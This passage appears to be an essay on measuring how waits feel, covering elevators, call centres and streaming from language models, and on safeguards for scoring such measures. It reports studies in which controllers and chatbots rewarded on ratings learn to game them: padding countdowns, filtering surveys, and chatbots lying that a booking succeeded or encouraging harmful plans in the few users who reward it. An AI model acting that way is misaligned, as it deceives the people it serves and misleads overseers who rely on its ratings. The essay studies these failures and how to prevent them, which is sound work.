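The estimate also depends on what the researcher assumes about p. If the man really thought his chance had fallen to 1%, the lower limit on his cost drops from 0.05r to 0.01r. Delay announcements seem to avoid this problem, since a caller who hears "about ten minutes" presumably expects to wait about ten minutes. The same researchers took up the idea in *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers*, using data from a centre with two priority classes. They found that the announcements affected whether callers hung up, and included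 this effect in a model where each caller has a fixed cost per minute.

That last assumption may be wrong. In *How Do Delay Announcements Shape Customer Behavior?*, Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2017) studied a medium-sized call centre and concluded that announcements change how much callers mind waiting, as well as how long they expect to wait. Callers minded each minute less after announcements that went with longer waits. Perhaps people who expect a long wait put the phone on speaker and do something else.

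This can mislead a researcher who assumes that each minute of waiting is equally bad, however long the caller expects to wait. Suppose getting through is worth 60 points to a woman who stays on the line whether she hears "10 minutes" or "20 minutes". Under that assumption, her staying for 20 minutes implies that she loses at most 3 points per minute. But she would also stay both times if she lost 5 points per minute when expecting to wait 10 minutes and 2.5 when expecting to wait 20, because she would lose 50 points either way. The researcher's per-minute figure for the shorter wait would then be at least 40% too low.

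Firms may also choose their announcements to learn about callers. *Managing Customer Expectations and Priorities in Service Systems* points out that a firm can tell what type of customer is calling from how they respond to a message. Someone who stays after hearing "20 minutes" is either patient or badly in need of the service. The message that best sorts callers may not be the most informative one, so a researcher who treats every announcement as a neutral forecast could misjudge both what callers expect and how much they mind waiting.

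### Scoring the stops

Some elevator dispatchers already try to score experience. They combine the wait, the ride and other features of a journey into what engineers call a pain index, an idea that Bird and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Smith and Peters. A simple version, with s for the number of seconds of riding that a passenger would accept to avoid one stop, is

pain = w × wait + ride + s × stops

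summed over everyone.

Suppose someone calls from floor 6. Car A is 15 seconds away but has four passengers, and the stop would delay each of them by ten seconds. Car B is empty and 45 seconds away. A controller that counts only waiting sends car A. With a waiting weight of 1.75 and no penalty for stops, car A adds 1.75 × 15 + 4 × 10 = 66.25 points and car B adds 1.75 × 45 = 78.75, so the controller still sends car A. If each passenger also minds the stop as much as ten extra seconds of riding (s = 10), car A's total rises to 106.25 and the controller should send car B. Any stop penalty s above about 3 seconds changes the decision.

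The formula can treat some stops as worse than others. Smith and Gerstenmeyer describe false stops, where the doors open and nobody gets in or out, and blind stops in double-deck elevators, where people in one cabin wait while passengers use the other. Passengers can't explain either delay. A display showing that the elevator is serving the other deck might therefore reduce the pain of a blind stop without shortening it. An engineer who installed one would have to estimate s again.

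Bird and colleagues suggest that a phone app could collect each passenger's preferences and send them to the dispatcher. This would suit a population that disagrees as much as their respondents did, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the dispatcher gives priority to passengers who report a high weight on waiting, everyone in a hurry will soon report one. Giving every passenger the same total weight to divide between waiting, riding and stops could limit this.

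### Text at reading pace

Engineers who run language models have done more than elevator companies to build people's experience of waiting into a scheduler, but not more to measure it. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many people share one server, and the usual scheduler handles their requests in order of arrival and produces each answer as fast as it can. In *Andes*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out that this wastes capacity when the server is busy. In one of their tests, the usual scheduler produced 11 tokens a second for each reader, while people read about 4.8. Their scheduler, also called Andes, pauses an answer once the reader has enough text to keep reading, and uses the time to start someone else's.

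Andes compares when each token reaches the reader with when it would have done so ideally. Add up the delays over all the tokens to get D. Then, for each token, take the time from its ideal moment until the reader finishes the whole answer, and add these up to get L. The score is

1 − D/L

which is 1 when no token is late and 0 when nothing arrives. In the simplest case, an answer starts d seconds late and then flows at exactly reading pace. If it takes R seconds to read, the formula reduces to

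score = R / (R + 2d)

A ten-second delay therefore gives a score of 0.33 for an answer that takes ten seconds to read, but 0.83 for one that takes 100 seconds. Liu and colleagues intended this, because they thought a good long answer should weaken the memory of a slow start. The peak-end experiments make this plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on readers.

The formula also makes the penalty for a late start concave, which the paper doesn't discuss. For an answer that takes a minute to read, a delay of ten seconds lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, and another ten seconds lower it only to 0.60. With a concave penalty, a simple queue does best by serving the newest arrival first. Andes instead ranks requests by how much serving them next would raise the score, divided by the memory they take up. Liu and colleagues expect this gain to grow as a request waits, which should help to keep anyone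 from waiting forever.

They also describe other possible objectives. One is to raise the lowest score, which would protect whoever is worst off. Another is to maximise the number of perfect scores, which would leave no reason to serve a request that is already late, as with callers who have already waited longer than a service-level target.

In a replay of an hour of real request traffic, Andes cut the average wait for the first token from 10.5 seconds to 1.8 and raised the average score from 0.88 to 0.99. Text arrived slightly more slowly, at 10.9 tokens a second instead of 11.2, but still much faster than people read. The first wait fell so much, and the text slowed so little, that Andes would do better on almost any sensible score. The exact formula for the score matters more when the server has no spare speed and has to delay somebody.

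A successor, *TokenFlow* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), uses a different formula. It gives points for each useful token, subtracts λ points for every second before the first one, and subtracts μ points for every second that the reader runs out of text. The ratio μ/λ resembles a waiting weight, because it is the number of seconds of waiting at the start that are as bad as one second of interruption. TokenFlow cut the longest 1% of first-token waits by up to 80%, but an engineer still has to get the ratio from readers. *QoNext* (2025) has a suitable design for this. It inserts pauses of three, five or seven seconds at the start of an answer or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, at three text speeds. Comparing people's reactions to the same pause in different places would show how much worse it is to be interrupted than to wait at the start.

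In *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, Xiao and Yang (2025) asked readers how fast they wanted text to appear. The text stopped at intervals, and readers said whether they wanted it faster or slower. The program adjusted the speed by two words a second at first, halved the step whenever a reader switched between faster and slower, and eventually let readers accept the current speed. In the first study, 100 people each read a bedtime story and a passage on economics. Keeping pace with 99% of readers required 21.2 words a second for the story and 12.0 for the economics passage. The second study recruited 200 people and used ten passages. Giving the easier passages more of the server's capacity reduced the computing needed to keep pace with 95% of readers by up to 16.8%.

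Xiao and Yang's rules for discarding careless answers weaken the result. They excluded anyone who always asked for faster text, and anyone who wanted the economics text faster than the story. This removed 21 of the 100 people in the first study. Some were probably clicking at random, but others may have been skimming, and a slower stream would annoy skimmers most. Removing everyone who wanted the hard text faster than the easy text also makes it almost certain that the rest will want it slower. The 95% is the share of people whose text arrived at least as fast as the speed they had chosen, not a satisfaction rating.

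### Learning a cost from comparisons

The "faster" and "slower" answers locate one preferred speed for each reader. To learn a whole cost function, researchers can ask people which of two experiences they prefer, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a formula to the answers. The usual model assumes that the lower-cost option wins more often as the gap widens. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of two journeys, then

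probability of choosing journey 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

At equal costs the probability is 1/2. Taking logarithms turns the formula into one that is easy to use:

ln(share choosing 2 / share choosing 1) = C₁ − C₂

Let a measure how much people dislike each second of waiting, and b how much they dislike each second of riding. Suppose 60% of people prefer waiting 15 seconds and riding 50 to waiting 30 and riding 30. Then 15a − 20b = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. One comparison can't determine two unknowns, so the researcher also offers a 20-second wait and a 50-second ride against the same alternative, and only 35% choose the longer ride. This gives 10a − 20b = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.619. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 5a = 1.024, so a is about 0.205 and b about 0.133. The waiting weight is a/b, or about 1.54.

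In practice, researchers offer many more pairs than there are unknowns and choose the values that make all the answers most probable. The negative of the fitted cost can then serve as a controller's reward. Only the ratio of a to b affects which journey the controller prefers. The overall size of a and b reflects how consistently people choose.

The method can find only what the formula has terms for. A formula with a single waiting weight would still produce a number when fitted to the elevator survey, although more than half the respondents gave answers that no such weight explains. A formula with separate values for the first 15 seconds of waiting, the next 15 and the rest would do better, as would one with a term for stops. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the passengers have a weight of 1 and the other half have a weight of 2.5, a controller that uses the average may suit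 neither group.

It would be better to have people compare real journeys than descriptions. A volunteer could go up in the morning, come down at lunch, and say which wait was worse. But this answer would depend on memory, so it would be better evidence of how bad the waits seemed in retrospect than of how bad they felt at the time.

### A test with two policies

Even without a perfect cost function, an engineer can tell whether the mean wait is a good enough guide by checking whether a better measure would lead them to choose a different controller.

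Suppose an engineer can switch an office building's lift dispatcher between two policies. Policy A minimises the mean wait, while policy B avoids stopping cars that already have people in them. The engineer chooses one at random each working day for two months. Randomising by passenger wouldn't work, because passengers share cars. The log records each passenger's wait, starting when a camera or other sensor detects them on the landing, and the time they spend in moving and stopped cars.

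Volunteers carry phones that buzz at random moments during their journeys, and each time they rate how unpleasant the journey feels right then, from 0 to 10. They must be able to answer with one tap, because a stop lasts only a few seconds. The prompts themselves may relieve boredom or draw attention to the time, so some volunteers should get far fewer of them, to test whether the number of prompts changes the answers.

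The engineer then fits the ratings to what was happening at each moment. Suppose discomfort after t seconds of waiting averages 2 + 0.05t, and a second in a moving car averages 1. Write e for the average rating in a stopped car. Adding up the discomfort over a journey, as Kahneman and colleagues proposed, gives an average per passenger of

2 × mean wait + 0.025 × mean squared wait + moving time + e × stopped time

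With invented logs, the comparison might look like this:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 20 s | 24 s |
| Mean squared wait | 800 s² | 900 s² |
| Time in a moving car | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time in a stopped car | 16 s | 10 s |
| Total discomfort if e = 1 | 106 | 110.5 |
| Total discomfort if e = 3 | 138 | 130.5 |

Policy A has the shorter mean wait. It also causes less discomfort if people mind a stopped car no more than a moving one, but it causes more discomfort if e is above 1.75.

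The engineer mainly has to find out whether e is above or below 1.75, which makes the test practical. Passengers spend about a fifth of these journeys in stopped cars, so 500 prompts would yield about 100 ratings from stopped cars. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.25. An average of 3 would then be clearly above 1.75, but an average of 2 would be too close to tell. If 50 volunteers each answer ten prompts, the uncertainty is greater, because some people give high ratings to everything. The other fitted numbers are uncertain too, so the engineer should check that the ranking stays the same when they change by reasonable amounts.

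Comparing the average ratings under the two policies would take far more data. With e at 3, the average second is rated about 2.09 under policy A and 2.04 under policy B. Reliably detecting the difference in total discomfort would take roughly 6,000 prompts under each policy. The fitted formula needs fewer prompts because it uses the lengths of the waits and stops from the log, which covers every passenger.

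In return, the engineer has to assume that the formula includes everything that matters. Policy B might also annoy more people by sending them to a different car at the last moment, which none of the four terms captures. One check is to fit the formula on policy A's days and see whether it predicts the ratings on policy B's. With 500 ratings, this could reveal an omission that adds 0.3 points to every second, or about 19 points to a journey, but it would probably miss one as small as the 7.5-point difference between the policies.

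## Optimising the feeling instead of the wait

If passengers' ratings can show that a stopped car is worse than it appears from the log, an engineer might go further and reward the controller for the ratings themselves. The reward would then cover boredom, annoyance at being overtaken and much else that the log omits. But ratings also depend on what passengers expected and when they were asked, so the controller can earn more reward by raising the ratings without changing the service.

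Suppose passengers rate each trip as they leave the elevator, and the controller chooses both which cars to send and what number to show on a countdown screen in the lobby. Training reinforces the choices that were followed by better ratings. At first these are mostly better choices of car, because a badly run elevator bank has many waits that can be shortened. Occasionally the controller also shows a few seconds more than the true forecast. The car then seems to arrive early, ratings rise slightly, and training makes inflated countdowns more common. Cutting a real wait by five seconds requires a car in the right place and may delay someone on another floor, while adding five seconds to the countdown uses no car time. As dispatching improves, more of the remaining gain in ratings comes from the screen.

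Maister's formula for satisfaction, perception minus expectation, has the same weakness, because lowering people's expectations raises the result as much as improving what they get.

### Better ratings for the same service

Smith and Gerstenmeyer recommend padding the displayed wait, so that the screen shows 15 seconds when an elevator should arrive in 10. They cite a rule from the design writer Donald Norman: "Set expectations, then meet or exceed them." An engineer sets their padding at a fixed amount. A controller trained on ratings would search for the amount that earned the highest ratings, perhaps a different one for each floor and hour.

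Progress displays can also raise ratings, even if they don't reflect actual progress. In the University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017), the computer scientist Eytan Adar gives the example of TurboTax, a tax program that plays a preset animation so that it appears to be working on the user's figures. The delay is meant to build customers' confidence. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recounts experiments by Buell and Norton in which people valued a simulated travel site more if it displayed its search while they waited, regardless of how many sites it actually searched.

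Chen and colleagues' own evidence comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly showed either a new answer as the model wrote it or the stored answer all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. A controller rewarded for votes might therefore learn to release stored answers slowly, although Chen and colleagues didn't test artificial slowing.

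The votes also did not reflect one drawback of waiting. Among answers that appeared gradually on the screen, slower ones did not detectably gain or lose votes. But each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question.

People can also misread a delay that has no display. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with delayed chatbot replies, about 31% of the comments on the delay attributed it to the model's thinking, although the researchers had set the delays themselves, as NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* explains.

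A system that decides whom to survey can raise its score without misleading anyone who is waiting. Suppose 100 people call a help line. Sixty get through quickly and would rate it 8, 30 get through after a long wait and would rate it 4, and 10 hang up and would rate it 1. The average over all 100 is 6.1. If the system surveys only people who reached an agent, the average is 6.7, and if it also skips half of those who waited a long time, the average is 7.2. The system could also raise its score by making the callers with long waits hang up, since the average would be 8 if all 30 did.

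The timing of the survey matters too, since people may be happiest just after an agent has solved their problem. The end of the wait also matters if people mainly remember its worst and last moments. A friendly greeting at the end of a long hold is a real improvement. But a controller scored on how people remember the wait could also raise its score by adding a few easier minutes to the end of a bad one, as in the pharmacy example.

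### Cautious estimates in an emergency department

In 2019, Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago wanted to make its emergency patients more satisfied but could not hire more staff or expand, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022). Ansari, Debo and colleagues instead tried changing what patients heard about their waits. They added a machine-learning program to the hospital's records system to forecast each patient's wait, as described in *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (2022). Some patients heard the median forecast, which half of such waits should exceed. Others heard the 70th percentile, which three in ten should exceed, or the 90th, which one in ten should exceed.

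Patients who heard a wait-time estimate were 21% more satisfied on average, according to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*. Estimates set at the 70th percentile of waiting times raised satisfaction most, and those at the 90th raised it less. Median estimates made no difference, as in the earlier emergency-room study.

Ansari and colleagues explain this with Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. People judge an outcome against a reference point, here the announced wait, and a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them. A longer estimate is easier to beat, but it is worse news at the start.

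These effects can put the best estimate somewhere above the median. Let A be the announced wait and W the actual one. Suppose each announced minute costs s points at the start, each minute the hospital is early earns g points, and each minute it is late costs h. Announcing one more minute then changes the average rating by about

h × P(W > A) + g × P(W < A) − s

where P is a probability. The best estimate makes this zero, so

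P(W < A) = (h − s) / (h − g)

With invented values of h = 2, g = 1 and s = 1.3, the answer is 0.7, the 70th percentile. With the same values, padding lowers the rating when the wait is certain. If an elevator will definitely arrive in 10 seconds, showing 15 gains 5 points at the end but loses 6.5 at the start. Under these assumptions, padding helps by reducing the risk of being late, so always adding five seconds isn't obviously the best policy, even for ratings.

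The benefit may not last. Laurens Debo, one of the researchers, warns that if a hospital always adds 30 minutes, patients will eventually learn to subtract them. Until then, the hospital could gain financially without treating anyone sooner, because the US Medicare programme ties some payments to patients' ratings.

A score based on cancellations could push estimates the other way, because a ride-sharing company may reduce cancellations by quoting waits that are too short. *Delay Information in Virtual Queues* describes an experiment on 1,425,745 rides that compared how neutral, optimistic and pessimistic estimates affected cancellations. *Are Ride-Sharing Platforms Tempting Riders with Optimistic Time Estimates?* describes another experiment, which used four people trained to act as patient or impatient riders to investigate whether companies quote waits that are too short. Wang, Singh and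 Zhang (2025) found that gaps between estimated and actual waits cause problems and negative emotions for passengers.

### Rewards that a system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this problem. Most methods for training an AI system assume that a person scores what happens in one fixed way. In the paper's model, this scoring can change, partly because of what the system does. The designer must then decide whether to use the person's scoring at the start, at each moment or at the end.

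In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as they come in, three exposures total +100. If only his final view counts, one exposure is enough for a positive score, because he is already a believer when he gives it.

A survey after a wait works like Bob's final view. The screen has already shaped passengers' expectations by the time they rate the elevator, so a controller that considers only one trip at a time still gains by padding. A longer horizon can help in some cases. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that wins clicks with misleading headlines but later loses users' trust, which only a system with a longer horizon would take into account. The same applies to padding if passengers learn to discount it.

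But a longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Suppose each month's rating is the expected wait minus the actual wait, and people expect whatever they got the month before. Write Wₜ for the mean wait in month t. The ratings for a year then add up to

(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W₁₁ − W₁₂) = W₀ − W₁₂

and everything between the start and the last month cancels. The controller gets the same total whether people wait one minute or ten from January to November, provided that December is quick. Real expectations don't adjust this neatly, and people also mind the waiting itself. Still, whenever a reward compares service with expectations, a controller can gain something by making people expect less.

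Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Some encourage influence that people may not want. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only choice they allow. Under one of these, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

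In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a language model for thumbs-up ratings. They started with small models that already behaved safely, and used other language models to play the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea.

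In another task, users asked for support with harmful plans such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Suppose encouragement scores one point more than sensible advice with the 2% and one point less with everyone else. Compared with giving everyone sensible advice, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points, while encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.02. A manager who looked only at the average would therefore see a slight improvement.

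Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations. However, the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

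All the feedback in these experiments was simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of it was unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce manipulative behaviour when feedback rewards it, but they do not measure how often real users' feedback rewards it.

### A scheduler with one number to show

An elevator dispatcher that only assigns cars cannot tell passengers anything false. If it also controls a countdown screen, it can mislead them, but only one number at a time, and it usually has no data on who is waiting. It could inflate the displayed wait more on certain floors but could hardly single out gullible people. A phone system may have each caller's number and history, and an automated agent that talks to callers has most of the options that Williams and colleagues' chatbot had.

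A single number can still do a good deal. Sailer, Klein and Steinhardt (2026), in *Honesty is the Best Policy ... or is it?*, simulated customers choosing where to collect parcels. Customers generally preferred lockers, which are open day and night, but a parcel went to a nearby shop if the locker was full. The operator showed each customer the chance that each locker would have room. An optimiser chose which chances to display, with the aim of maximising customers' total satisfaction with where their parcels ended up. With lockers assigned in order of booking, the results were:

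| What customers saw | Satisfaction compared with no information | Locker choices that ended up at a shop |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 13.4% |
| True chances | +12.8% | 5.5% |
| Any chances the optimiser chose | +17.2% | 2.7% |

True information produced about three-quarters of the possible gain. To get the rest, the optimiser understated 11.3% of the chances, by 29 percentage points on average. This kept some customers away from lockers that others would need more. As a result, 7.2% of customers were better off than they would have been with true information and 12.2% were worse off, though the average gain was nearly three times the average loss.

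Sailer and colleagues also tried an optimiser that considered only the customer who was booking. It hardly distorted the chances, although it was free to, and satisfaction rose by 12.9%. So in this simulation, the main use of false numbers was to move one customer aside for another.

These distortions raised total satisfaction with the actual outcomes, which padding the wait time shown on an elevator's screen may not do. But the simulated customers believed every number, while real customers who use the lockers often might notice that the stated chances were too low.

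### The comfort and the lie

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue that designers should study deception that helps users instead of treating all deception as taboo. They call deception benevolent if it is "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* gives examples, including amusement-park signs that overstate the queue and a bus stop with no bus service outside a care home in Düsseldorf. Residents with dementia who set off for a home they no longer have may wait at the stop until someone gently invites them back in. The stop would score badly on any measure of waiting time, but it can spare a confused person a walk into the city and a police search.

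The case for improving how a wait feels is strong even without such examples. A patient who spends an hour calm instead of anxious has had a better hour, even though the measured wait is the same. Mirrors and honest explanations can provide some of this benefit without creating a false belief.

False information is different because people act on it. A patient who is told two hours when the likely wait is one hour may go home, and Batt and Terwiesch note that patients who leave an emergency department risk medical harm. A caller who is told five minutes when the wait will be twenty may stay on hold and miss a train. *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* uses over 1.3 million visits in Hong Kong to estimate how many patients know about the announced waits and how strongly they react to them. If patients choose hospitals by announced wait, overstating the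 wait at one hospital could crowd another.

A padded estimate may do no harm to someone who would have waited anyway, but the system can't distinguish that person from someone who would have left or made other plans. The operator benefits in both cases, so it is a poor judge of whether the deception is benevolent.

A useful test is whether the comfort would survive if people knew how it worked. A mirror still occupies someone who knows why it is there. A cautious estimate can also work openly if the hospital says "seven in ten patients wait less than 50 minutes" instead of presenting 50 minutes as the expected wait. Giving a range is also an honest way to express uncertainty. Zhang's *Essays on Delay Information in Virtual Queues* used field experiments to study ranges and single estimates on a ride-sharing platform. TurboTax's animation, however, would probably lose its effect if users knew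 it was preset.

Operators may not have to answer this question before they start. The ethics office that considered the emergency-department experiment declared it "not human research".

### Safeguards

The most direct protection against padding is to score the forecasts. For an estimate that is meant to be the 70th percentile, a standard score charges 0.7 points for each minute that the wait runs over and 0.3 for each minute that it falls short. Announcing one more minute then changes the expected charge by about

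0.3 × P(W < A) − 0.7 × P(W > A)

which is zero when P(W < A) is 0.7. A forecaster who wants the lowest charge should therefore announce the true 70th percentile.

An average accuracy score can hide large distortions, however. Across all the chances that Sailer and colleagues' optimiser displayed, the average distortion was only about 3 percentage points, because most of the chances were nearly true. Engineers should check accuracy separately for different floors, hours and kinds of caller. They can also limit each number individually, as Sailer and colleagues do by requiring

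|displayed chance − true chance| ≤ τ

where τ is the largest distortion allowed. Each further increase in τ added less to satisfaction than the one before. To enforce the limit, the operator needs good estimates of the true chances, and those in the simulation were off by between 0.4 and 3.5 percentage points on average.

A dispatcher can also make its forecasts look accurate by delaying cars. If the screen says 15 seconds and the car could arrive in 10, holding the car for five seconds gives a perfect accuracy score. Measured waits should therefore stay in the objective as a constraint. For example, the controller might be allowed to raise ratings only if the mean wait and the mean squared wait are no worse than under the old controller. This constraint protects passengers' time but doesn't prevent false estimates. It also rules out some changes passengers would welcome, such as a slightly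 longer wait for a ride with fewer stops, unless the engineer allows a small margin.

Surveys should include people who left. The simplest way is to choose people at random when they join the queue, before anyone can tell how their wait will end, and contact them later whatever happened. Some won't answer, but we can still calculate the range in which the average for everyone must lie. If 80% answer and their average is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average for everyone is between 5.6 and 7.6. If a new controller raises the score by less than that uncertainty, the improvement could come entirely from a change in who answers. Records of what people do next are also a useful check, as the missing follow-up questions on compar:IA show.

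Preventing the controller from changing the display is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because it removes the action instead of penalising it. When Williams and colleagues used a filter to block one kind of deception, training produced another. A separate program can forecast the waits and run the screen while the controller only assigns cars. Even then, if the program learns from past waits, a period of slow service will lengthen its forecasts, and the controller can earn good ratings by beating them.

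An engineer can prevent this by using the ratings to fit the reward formula instead of rewarding the controller for the ratings themselves. In the test with two policies, ratings from a fixed survey determined how much weight to give each second in a stopped car. The controller could then train on logged waits, rides and stops, with no reward for changing passengers' expectations. The engineer would have to repeat the survey from time to time, because a formula fitted to this year's passengers may not suit next year's.
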